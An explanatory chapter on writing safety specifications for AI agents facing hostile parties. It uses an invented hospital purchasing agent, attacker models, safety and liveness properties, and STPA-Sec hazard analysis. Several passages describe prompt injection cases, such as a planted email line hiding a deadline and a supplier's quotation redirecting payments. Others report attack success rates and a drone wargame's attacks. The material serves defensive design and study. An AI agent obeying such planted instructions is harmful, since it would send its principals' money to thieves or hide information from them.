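# Specifying Safety Properties for AI Systems in Adversarial Multi-Party Environments

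## What a safety specification says, and how hostile parties change it

A safety specification defines what a system must keep doing and what it must never do, under explicit assumptions about its surroundings. Engineers have long written specifications for railway signals, aircraft and medical devices. They are harder to write for AI systems, partly because these systems act on language, so almost any text that reaches them can change what they do. AI systems also increasingly deal with strangers, including other people's AI systems, and some of these would gain from deceiving them. In an adversarial multi-party environment, several parties with different interests can send the system messages, and at least one of them may be lying.

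### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps instead of answering a single question. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set it up, and a task from its user. At each step the model writes some text and, if the task requires anything from outside, one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a request to search a catalogue, send an email or transfer money. The reply is added to the text the model reads before its next step, and the loop ends when the model produces a step with no tool call. Agents can also hand work to other agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*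 (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the example of a financial planner in which one agent gathers market data, another calculates risk and a third makes the investment.

The weakness of this design is that instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text. Traditional software keeps code and data apart, but nothing enforces that boundary inside an agent's context. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads as data, such as a web page, an invoice or a message from another agent. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so the agent may do what the hidden text asks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a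 user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains text telling the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats the problem as one of authority. Whoever writes a web page has the right to decide what it contains, and a tool provider has the right to return data, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task. This framing is useful for writing specifications because it shifts attention from how suspicious a piece of text looks to who sent it and what that sender may decide. An attacker doesn't need to break in, only to persuade the agent to use its permissions, because the agent "already has the permissions it needs," as a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security said in Infosecurity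 Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

### A hospital's purchasing agent

In an invented example, a hospital runs an AI agent that buys medical supplies. The agent may pay up to 5,000 euros per order and 50,000 euros in any 30-day period. It takes instructions from a pharmacist and a finance officer. It deals with the agents of 12 suppliers, and nobody at the hospital knows in advance which of them, if any, are hostile.

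Suppose a supplier's agent sends a hospital a quotation for surgical gloves, and a line near the bottom reads as if it came from the hospital: the finance department has changed its procedures, and all open invoices should now be paid to the account below. The supplier may set the price of its gloves, but it has no say over where the hospital sends its money. A person in the purchasing office would probably notice this difference, and the specification must ensure that the hospital's agent respects it too.

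An instruction such as "handle money responsibly" would give the builders of the hospital's agent little guidance, and testers would have no way to check whether the agent follows it. Four terms help make the instruction more precise.

A *function* is something the system must be able to do, such as checking who sent a message. A *property* is a statement about the system's behaviour that is either true or false. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) treats a property as something that assigns true or false to every possible sequence of states. For an agent, the relevant sequence is its trace, the ordered record of its actions and observations. "The agent never pays more than 5,000 euros for one order" is a property, because anyone with the trace can check the payments. "The agent handles money responsibly" is not yet one, because two honest people could read the same trace and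 disagree. A *requirement* is a function or property that the people responsible for the system have decided it must have. The *specification* collects the requirements and states the assumptions under which they should hold, for instance that no attacker has the finance officer's password.

Turning vague aims into properties is harder for agents than for most software. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, points out that goals such as "use tools safely" or "escalate appropriately" are partial, depend on context and extend over time. An agent can also take different paths from the same starting point. The survey concludes that validation has to cover whole trajectories in context. For example, the hospital's monthly limit allows ten orders of 5,000 euros within 30 days but not an eleventh, even though that order looks identical to the others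 when checked alone.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Computer scientists distinguish two basic kinds of property. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. They differ in whether a finite record can prove a violation. If the agent breaks the 5,000-euro limit, an auditor can point to the payment that did it. If the hospital demands only that every approved order eventually goes out, no finite record can prove a violation, because an order that has not gone out by Tuesday might still go out on Wednesday. Every property combines a safety part and a liveness part, a result that Lamport credits to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider.

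The word "safety" can mislead newcomers because its technical sense has no necessary link with harm. "The agent never orders on a Sunday" is a safety property whether or not Sunday orders hurt anyone. "The agent eventually reorders insulin when stocks run low" is a liveness property, even though lives may depend on it. Allegrini and colleagues use both senses of "safety". In the everyday sense, they use safety to mean preventing harmful consequences, functionality to mean doing the task correctly, and security to mean dealing with adversaries who try to undermine either. In the technical sense, their financial planner has the safety property that it never invests before the risk calculation is finished, and the liveness property that every request eventually gets a response.

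A guarantee that a morphine order will "eventually" go out is of little use to a ward that has run out. Lamport addresses this objection in *Session 9 Liveness* and notes that adding a time limit changes the kind of property. "The order goes out within two working days" is a safety property, because after two days anyone can tell from the record whether it was met. Lamport still finds the version without a deadline worth checking, because a program that can get stuck forever will miss every deadline.

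### Why malice differs from bad luck

Much of safety engineering deals with faults that happen by chance, such as worn parts, dropped network messages and typing mistakes. A designer who knows roughly how often each fault occurs can add a spare part or a second check and work out how much risk remains. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, the computer scientists Anderson and Needham called designing for such faults programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. They argued that designing against a malicious opponent is closer to programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

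One of their cases comes from a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight, when the central computers were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine decrypted the PIN and compared it with what the customer typed. A thief with a card-writing device could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's, type his own PIN and take the other person's money. He didn't have to break the encryption, because nothing in the design linked the PIN to the account number. Random damage to a card would hardly ever have produced another customer's valid account number, so years of ordinary wear would not have revealed the flaw. The glove quotation exploits the same kind of gap. If the purchasing agent checks that a supplier's name is genuine, but nothing ties the name to a bank account, a payment can pass the check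 and still go to a thief.

For this reason, an average success rate is a poor guide to how a system will fare under attack. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The share that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted, and a real attacker who finds a message that works can keep using it. The contestants did have an easier job than most real attackers, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

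Newer models resist prompt injection better, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the figure within 15 attempts was 20.0%. Where the attack takes place matters even more. In Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. On a system that the model operated through a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some targets held out,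 which suggests that the weakness is concentrated in particular places, and an attacker who can choose the target will look for them.

A long list of blocked attacks can also mislead. He and colleagues retrained two versions of a small model, each on the attacks that one of two automated tools had found against it. One tool had succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and the other on 33.39%, but the version trained on the more successful tool's attacks was easier to hijack. The most effective of three new attacks hijacked it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other version. The test covered only 40 tasks, though the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026). The researchers suggest, as a partial explanation, that the more successful tool kept rewording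 a few tricks.

In a hostile setting, the hospital therefore needs a specification that must hold for every message a given kind of attacker could send, and the specification must state what that attacker can do. A target such as "The agent pays the right supplier 99.5% of the time" may be sensible for typing errors, but it is not enough against an attacker.

### An agent that never acts

A system can satisfy any list of prohibitions on actions by doing nothing. A purchasing agent that never buys anything never overpays, never pays a thief and never exceeds its monthly limit. People tend to write such prohibitions first when they are worried about attack. The newsletter Computer Things goes further and says that a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties and never does anything good. That is slightly too strong, given Lamport's remark about deadlines, because an idle agent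 does break "the order goes out within two working days".

Real defences fall into the same trap. He and colleagues observe that an agent which halts before an unauthorised action has stopped the attack and has also left its user's task undone. They accordingly set three requirements for a defence:

- under attack, the agent does not carry out the attacker's task;
- under attack, it still completes the user's task;
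- with no attack under way, it completes tasks about as often as it did before the defence.

The second of these is the easiest to forget. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags, including any information the agent needed from it. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the method from He and colleagues, according to Help Net Security, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The same model completed 61.86% with no attack and no defence.

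An attacker can also exploit the agent's caution. If the purchasing agent drops any supplier whose message looks suspicious, a dishonest supplier can send suspicious messages in a competitor's name. If the spending limit is absolute, a hostile party can use up the budget by talking the agent into ten plausible orders of 5,000 euros. The agent must then turn down an urgent order for antibiotics, and a ward goes without its drugs. The agent has broken no prohibition in either case. The specification should therefore state from the start what must keep happening, both in normal operation and during an attack.

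### Who may give instructions

A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions the system should follow. The number of principals and the relationships between them affect what the specification must contain.

With a single principal, a specification mainly has to separate that person's instructions from everything else. If the purchasing agent answered only to the pharmacist, it would treat text from any other source as information to weigh, never as an order. The hard part would be recognising the pharmacist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that this difficulty is separate from resisting hidden instructions. The model was the company's most robust so far on an external prompt injection benchmark, yet it was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

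When several ranked principals give instructions, genuine instructions can conflict. The pharmacist orders 4,800 euros' worth of an antibiotic an hour after the finance officer froze all spending. Both messages are authentic and both senders are authorized to give instructions, so checking identities won't resolve the conflict. The hospital needs a chain of command that determines whose instruction prevails, and it may want a different one for medical questions than for financial ones.

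Sometimes the agents have no common superior. In a second version of the invented case, seven independent hospitals each have an agent, and the agents must share out a scarce drug. Each agent still answers to its own hospital, but nobody can give orders to all seven. The agents are *peers*, meaning that none commands another. A peer's message may be an offer, a promise, a report of how many patients are waiting, or a lie. Akbir, in *Why multi-agent safety is important*, compares the difference between a peer and the rest of the environment to getting wet in a playground, where the cause might be rain or a new child with a water gun. You can talk the child into putting the gun down, but you can't change the rain. The hospitals compete for the drug but share an interest in a workable arrangement, and how each behaves depends on what it expects of the others.

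### What the hospital has to settle

Before the purchasing agent spends any money, the people writing its specification need answers to questions like these:

- Who can send the agent a message or change what it reads, and what might a hostile supplier know, control and want?
- Which outcomes is the hospital trying to prevent? Losing money to fraud is one and running out of a drug is another, and a rule against the first can bring about the second.
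- Which functions must go on working in the middle of an attack, and which can the agent suspend?
- What exactly counts as an order? If two orders of 4,500 euros for the same goods count separately, the limit of 5,000 euros means little.
- When the pharmacist and the finance officer disagree, whose instruction prevails, and how does the agent know that a message really comes from either of them?
- When the agent is unsure, should it pay, wait or ask, and how long may it wait?
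- What happens to these rules when the agent passes part of a job to another agent?
- Which rules should a separate program enforce, in case an attacker does fool the model?
- What evidence would justify letting the agent handle real money?

The seven hospitals sharing a scarce drug must answer most of the questions a single hospital does, and some others. They have to agree on what counts as a fair share and how to check a claim about waiting patients. They also have to decide how to respond when one hospital's agent tells the other six different things, and how to give a hospital that could gain by cheating a reason to keep to the agreement.

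## Listing the parties and stating what an attacker can do

An *attacker model* states what a system's designers assume hostile parties know, control and want. Designers usually start building one by listing every party that can affect the system, including friendly ones, because a friendly party can make mistakes or lose a password.

### Four entries for each party

For each party, the designers record:

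- what it wants;
- what it can see;
- what it can send to the agent, or change in the material the agent reads;
- what the agent may believe on its word alone.

The list should include parties that people don't usually think of as talking to the agent, such as the company that runs the hospital's email, which could delay or alter a message.

What a party can see affects how convincing its lies are. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes that an attacker may know an agent's system prompt and tools, and may infer its current task by watching it. A supplier that receives three requests in a week for the same antibiotic can guess that the hospital is running short.

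The last entry needs the most care. As with the glove quotation, a supplier has the authority to set the price of its goods but not to decide where the hospital sends its money. Even a claim the supplier is entitled to make may be false, so if it promises that the gloves will arrive on Thursday, the purchasing agent needs other evidence or a fallback. Authority also limits what an agent may share. In an example from *GreyZone* (2026), an agent may read private information to help an authorised user but must not disclose it to another participant.

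Published threat models differ on which parties to trust, even for similar agents. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) trusts the user, distrusts every outside source of content, and calls the agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it doesn't set out to break rules but may mistake planted text for an instruction. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) places the language model outside the trust boundary. It assumes that injection will sometimes work and examines whether the surrounding software carries out the model's bad request.

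### The standard attacker models

The mildest model is the *crashed party*, which stops responding and never resumes. Even this is difficult to design for, because nobody can tell a crashed party from a slow one. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proves that when messages may take any length of time, every protocol for agreeing on a yes-or-no value might run forever, even with a single faulty participant. The designer therefore has to set deadlines and decide what the agent does when one passes.

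A *self-interested party* breaks the rules only when it gains by doing so. *Fair Exchange* (Torabi Dashti and Mauw) gives the example of a passenger and a taxi driver who don't trust each other. The passenger tears a 100-euro note in two and gives the driver one half, with the other half due on arrival. The driver now has a reason to complete the trip, and the passenger has no reason to keep a useless half-note. The scheme fails if either of them is willing to hurt the other without gaining from it. It also depends on knowing what people want. For the same reason, *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) requires a known formula for what each self-interested party gains and loses, including the threat of fines.

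A *Byzantine party* may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different listeners. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, and a traitor can tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. The model covers software bugs, stolen passwords and malice alike, so the designer doesn't have to guess at motives. But the agent can't rely on any one party's unsupported word, and honest parties must usually outnumber Byzantine ones by some margin. Aiyer and colleagues point out that the model also needs a limit on how many parties misbehave, and that no such limit is believable where everyone could profit from cheating. Their protocols allow a limited number of Byzantine parties and treat all the others as self-interested, which seems a reasonable starting point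 for 12 suppliers.

In the Byzantine generals problem of Lamport and colleagues, a traitorous general can lie, but messages arrive unaltered and the recipient knows who sent them. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) drops both assumptions. Its attacker can intercept, alter and replay any message, and is also a legitimate user who can start conversations with anyone, though he can't break the encryption. In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret that only Bob can decrypt, and Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for the named sender and returning it. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it, so Bob returns the secret in a form the attacker can read. Encrypting the sender's name together with the secret stops the attack, but adding another layer of encryption to this repaired version makes it breakable again.

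Defending against an attacker who controls the network requires protecting every message cryptographically. The attacker can also destroy messages, so guaranteeing that something will eventually happen requires another assumption. Torabi Dashti and Mauw assume a *resilient channel*, which delivers every message sooner or later, and argue that people who can't get through over a network can still use the post. But encryption doesn't protect against a message that really comes from a supplier and contains a planted instruction.

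When hostile parties form a *colluding group*, their agreement is no longer evidence that what they say is true. If the purchasing agent checks a quotation against two other suppliers' prices, three suppliers working together can defeat the check. Aiyer and colleagues count any colluding parties as Byzantine and allow a single adversary to coordinate them all. A group can also form without its members planning it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions through a network because the other agents trust it.

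An *adaptive attacker* studies the defence before choosing an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences this way, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The hospital should therefore write its specification as though every supplier had read it.

An attacker model should also specify how long an attacker's influence can last. Chu notes that a planted document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that build up across sessions.

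### Opponents who are probably rational

The hospital will bargain badly if it treats every supplier as Byzantine, but one hostile supplier can do a lot of damage if the hospital treats them all as sensible traders. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a position between these two. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, all players are assumed to be rational and none can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player using a maximin strategy assumes that opponents will do as much harm as they can, even if they hurt themselves, and secures the best result available in that case.

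In a *safe equilibrium*, the player specifies a probability, ε, that an opponent behaves arbitrarily, which is modeled as doing the player the greatest possible harm. Otherwise, the opponent pursues its own interests. The player chooses the best reply to this mixture.

Ganzfried's first example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other +1. If neither swerves, both score −10. If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, swerving yields −*q* on average and going straight yields (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.1, and swerving is better when *q* is higher. A worst-case opponent always goes straight, so once ε, the probability of facing one, passes 0.1, the player should always swerve. When ε is below 0.1, the player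 can play the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, swerving 90% of the time.

In a second example, a defender guards one of three targets. The Nash strategy works for ε up to about 0.31, the maximin strategy works from about 0.57, and a third strategy works in between. A designer may therefore need only a rough estimate of ε, unless it is close to a threshold.

Ganzfried adds that an "irrational" opponent may simply value the outcomes differently from how the player assumes. A hijacked supplier's agent would look like this to the hospital. Somebody still has to supply the probability, and small probabilities add up. If each of the 12 suppliers independently had a 5% chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile supplier would be about 46%. The method suits decisions in which the hospital can tolerate occasional losses, such as how much spare stock to keep in case a supplier breaks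 a promise, but it is poorly suited to deciding which bank account to pay.

### Failures that involve several parties

Some failures need no attacker. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, looks at cases in which an agent that could have done well harms its own results because of what other agents do, whether or not anyone means harm. He distinguishes five kinds:

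- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee. Two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
- **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Scientists competing for a fixed pool of grants put effort into applications that could have gone into research.
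- **Adversarial misalignment:** an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's picture of how others can influence the system. Some traders make trades that start a price movement, lure others into buying or selling, and profit from the result.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence. A seller can post fake reviews and discourage unhappy customers from writing real ones.
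- **Goal co-option:** an opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on. By changing a limited number of the labels from which a classifier learns, an attacker can make it perform much worse.

The first two are easy to miss if one lists only attackers. Twelve honest suppliers whose agents set prices by watching one another could unintentionally drive up the price of saline. Manheim considers the list conceptually complete but acknowledges that it concentrates on failures between two parties, and so leaves out an attacker who manipulates one agent through another. Prompt injection also fits the list awkwardly. The closest match is input spoofing, but Manheim has false evidence in mind, whereas an injected message can simply contain an order.

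### Models that are too weak or too strong

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity by exchanging secret random numbers. Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how an ordinary user of the network could defeat it:

1. Alice opens a genuine session with the attacker and sends him her random number.
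2. The attacker sends the number on to a bank, claiming to be Alice.
3. The bank replies with a random number of its own, encrypted so that only Alice can read it.
4. The attacker forwards this reply to Alice, whose computer takes it for his own answer, decrypts the number and sends it back to him.
5. He passes the number to the bank, which now believes it is dealing with Alice and would accept an order to transfer £1,000 to him.

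Adding the responder's name to the encrypted reply prevents this attack. But anyone who assumed that all registered users were honest would have had no reason to look for it, and could have kept believing the protocol was sound.

Recent work on agents leaves similar gaps but states them openly. *ATrust* (2026) assumes that third-party service providers are benign and that the attacker only plants data on their platforms, for instance by emailing the user. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) excludes attackers who alter content on its way to the agent. These limits are reasonable for a research project, but a hospital that bought a defence tested only under *ATrust*'s assumptions would have no evidence that it works against a supplier whose agent had turned hostile.

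An attacker model that is too strong can make a property impossible to guarantee. In a *fair exchange*, either both sides receive what they were promised or neither does. Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain that no two-party protocol can guarantee this if one side may be Byzantine, even when every message arrives on time. At some point one side has everything it needs while the other is still waiting for a last message, which a dishonest party can withhold. A mediator whom both sides trust solves the problem, but the designers must then assume that the mediator is honest. If the hospital suspected everyone, including its pharmacist, its finance officer and its bank, the purchasing agent could not safely carry out any order.

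One way around this is to state different attacker models for different guarantees. The agent should respect its spending limits even if an attacker controls the whole network. It can be guaranteed to place an urgent order only if it can still reach at least one honest supplier.

### The hospital's table of parties

Suppose that an attacker has taken over one supplier's agent and that the hospital doesn't know which. Its table might look like this:

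| Party | Wants | Can see | Can send or change | What the agent may believe on its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Drugs in stock when wards need them | Stock, orders, prices | Orders and cancellations | Which supplies the hospital needs, after an identity check |
| Finance officer | Spending within budget, no fraud | Orders, payments, budget | Spending freezes, suppliers' account details | Budget decisions and account details, after an identity check |
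| Eleven other suppliers' agents | Profitable sales | The hospital's requests and orders to them | Quotations, invoices, delivery dates | The price of their own goods |
| Compromised supplier's agent | Money sent to the attacker's account | The same, plus the hospital's specification | Any text at any time, under the supplier's real name | The price of its own goods |
| Hospital's bank | Valid payments, no liability | Payments and balances | Payment confirmations | Whether a payment went through |
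| Email and network operators | Paying customers | Who writes to whom, and any unencrypted text | Delays, losses, altered messages | Nothing about a message's contents |
| The agent's own language model | No separate aim assumed | Everything the agent reads | Proposed orders and payments | Nothing that would release money without a separate check |

The last column is the same for all 12 suppliers because the purchasing agent can't tell which one is compromised. The attacker can still quote an absurd price or promise gloves that never arrive. But new account details from any supplier have no effect until the finance officer confirms them.

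In its attacker model, the hospital assumes that one supplier's agent is Byzantine, holds the supplier's genuine credentials, has studied the hospital's defences and may wait weeks before acting on something it planted earlier. This agent resembles the attacker in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, who "controls content, not code" and may try to redirect a payout. It can't forge messages from the pharmacist or the finance officer, alter the hospital's software or cut off its telephones. The other 11 suppliers pursue their own profits and don't collude with it. The assumption that they don't collude is probably the weakest, because several suppliers may rent their agents from the same software company, where a single break-in could compromise all of those agents.

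## Deriving requirements from losses and hazards

An attacker model describes what a hostile supplier can do, but it doesn't specify how the purchasing agent must behave. Safety engineers work that out by starting from the outcomes they want to prevent. One method is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT and engineers use on aircraft, cars and railways.

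Many older methods look for parts that might break and trace the consequences, so they tend to miss accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from Washington state's ferries in their STPA handbook. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars even though nothing had failed, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived to pull the cars ashore. STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something has to keep the system's behaviour within limits, and the analyst looks for ways in which that control could be inadequate.

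### From a loss to a constraint

The analysis starts with *losses*, the outcomes that the people affected want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas suggest asking each group what it values and turning each value into a loss. The hospital values its money and its patients' health, so two of its losses are "money lost" and "a patient harmed by lack of a drug". A loss shouldn't mention a cause such as human error, because that would narrow the analysis from the start.

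A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Engineers separate hazards from losses because they control only part of what causes a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant can't choose the wind direction, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, the hospital can't stop thieves from opening bank accounts, but it can control where it sends its money. One of its hazards is "a payment goes to an account that nobody at the hospital has approved". This causes a loss if the account belongs to a thief, but not if it really belongs to the supplier.

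If the hazard is that a payment goes to an unapproved account, reversing it gives a first constraint that payments must go only to approved accounts. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should define what unsafe means.

Next, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has a *process model*, its beliefs about whatever it controls. At the hospital, the pharmacist and the finance officer are at the top, the purchasing agent is below them, and the orders and payments are at the bottom. Suppliers' messages enter from the side, as information rather than commands.

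A supplier can still cause the agent to act, for instance by raising a price, without having authority over it. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control has to respond, but the pilot doesn't command it. On such a diagram, a prompt injection is information that the agent obeys as if it were a command. Drawing the diagram can also reveal missing feedback. If the finance officer never sees which account a payment went to, the officer can't notice when it was the wrong one.

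The analyst then takes each command in turn and asks when it would create a hazard. An *unsafe control action* can take four forms:

| Form | An aircraft's automatic brakes | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that the situation requires | No braking after landing | Leaves a genuine invoice unpaid, so the supplier stops delivering a drug |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff | Pays into an account changed by a supplier's message |
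| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Pays before the finance officer has finished checking new account details |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Keeps a standing order running after the pharmacist has cancelled it |

The last form applies only to commands that continue over time, so it fits a standing order but not a single payment.

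Each entry has to describe the real circumstances that make the command dangerous. "The agent pays because it believes the new account is genuine" is not a valid entry because it gives a cause, and causes belong to a later step. The analyst then reverses the entry to get a constraint on the controller. For the hospital, the analyst starts from "money lost", links it to "payment sent to an account changed by a supplier's message", and derives the rule that the agent must not pay into a changed account until the finance officer has confirmed the change. The hospital's table of parties already contained this rule, but only as a judgement about whom to believe. The derivation lets anyone who wants to relax the rule trace it back to the loss it prevents.

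The final step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a correct command might go wrong on its way. Each scenario can produce a further requirement:

- A supplier's message claims that the finance officer has already approved the new account, and the agent believes it. The hospital must keep its record of approvals where no supplier's message can change it.
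- The finance officer checks the new account by calling the telephone number in the supplier's message. The officer must use contact details that the hospital held before the message arrived.
- The agent sends a correct payment instruction, but somebody alters the account number before it reaches the bank. The bank must be able to detect the change.
- A genuine supplier changes banks while the finance officer is on leave. Nobody confirms the new account, and deliveries stop. A deputy must be able to confirm it within a fixed time.

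The fourth scenario arises from the rule itself, which protects the hospital's money at some risk to its patients. An analyst who had listed only "money lost" would have had no reason to look for this scenario. Leveson and Thomas also allow for constraints that apply after a hazard has occurred. For example, if a payment reaches an unapproved account, the hospital must detect it and try to get the money back.

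### What the security version changes

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted the method to deliberate attacks under the name STPA-Sec. Analysts identify losses, hazards and unsafe control actions as before, and consider the adversary when they write loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas tell them to ask whether an adversary could inject, forge, tamper with, intercept or read each command and piece of feedback. For example, an aircraft's brakes may fail to engage because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly to signal a landing, or because somebody has forged the wheel-speed signal. The unsafe control action is the same in both cases, so a single team can study both accidents and attacks.

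The larger change is that Young and Leveson direct a security team's attention first to the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state, rather than to the usual list of who might attack, by what route, and which barrier would stop them. The main argument for this order is that designers control their own system but have little control over its attackers, whose numbers, motives and methods they mostly have to guess. A list of losses is also short and fairly stable, while new threats keep appearing. A hospital that prepares for sophisticated hackers may overlook a careless procedure that an amateur could exploit. The rule about changed accounts works whether the wrong details come from a thief, a dishonest employee of the supplier or a clerk who mistyped a digit.

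The hospital still needs an attacker model when it starts from losses. It can't work out from the list of losses whether to assume that somebody can forge the finance officer's messages, and a defence that is adequate without such forgeries may be useless with them. The hospital uses the attacker model in the last step, to determine which scenarios it has to take seriously.

### A wargame with drones

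*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University about a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. An AI agent lets one human operator supervise the whole swarm, and a computer vision model looks for intruders. The Blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences, while the Red team used a modified version to design attacks.

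Red knew the system only from the outside. It inferred the responsibilities any such system would have, including planning a route, avoiding obstacles and remembering what to report, and looked for attacks that would work no matter how Blue had built the system. Blue's design included all five responsibilities that Red inferred.

The two teams named the same four losses: death or injury, lost equipment, failure to defend the base, and leaked information. Blue ranked death or injury first, while Red ranked leaked information first. They also identified mostly the same hazards, although Blue missed one, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

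They agreed much less about attacks. Red found 21, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded.

Three of Red's ideas aimed at the same unsafe control action, in which a drone raises no alert although an unidentified person is present:

- Red disguised its troops as friendly forces. The attack failed because Blue used machine-readable tags to identify its own people.
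- Red gave its troops patches with patterns that confuse image recognition. Blue had considered defences, but only practical tests could settle whether they would work.
- Red exploited the drones' habit of leaving their route to investigate anything ambiguous. It created ambiguous signals in one place to draw a drone away from the real threat. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

The lured drone was working as designed, so a search for broken parts would not have found this weakness. Many of the other attacks also bypassed the AI model. Red proposed stringing up wires less than a millimetre thick, draining a drone's battery, flooding the operator with alerts and triggering the drones' fail-safes. Walsh and colleagues see this breadth as an advantage of the method, because testers of generative AI often concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it.

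The results also show that analysts can miss many attacks even when they have a set of categories described as complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four forms of unsafe control action "provably complete", and as categories they may well be, but people still have to think of the circumstances in which each form becomes dangerous and the tricks that could bring those circumstances about. Blue had all four categories and foresaw fewer than half of Red's attacks. The figure of 11 unforeseen attacks is a minimum, since a different Red team might have thought of others.

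Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, also report that it found everything older methods found, and more, in every comparison made. The drone exercise can't test this strong claim because no team used another method.

Teams with opposite aims produced nearly the same losses and hazards, so the hospital can rely on those short lists more than on any list of attacks. Constraints that don't depend on foreseeing the attack are therefore especially valuable. The rule about changed accounts, for example, blocks tricks nobody has thought of yet, provided they work by changing an account. The hospital should also ask a second team to attack its analysis, since the first team is unlikely to see its own blind spots.

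### From requirements to rules that a program can check

People can still disagree about what a constraint written in ordinary language requires. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive requirements for an agent and then turns them into rules precise enough for software to enforce. The example agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

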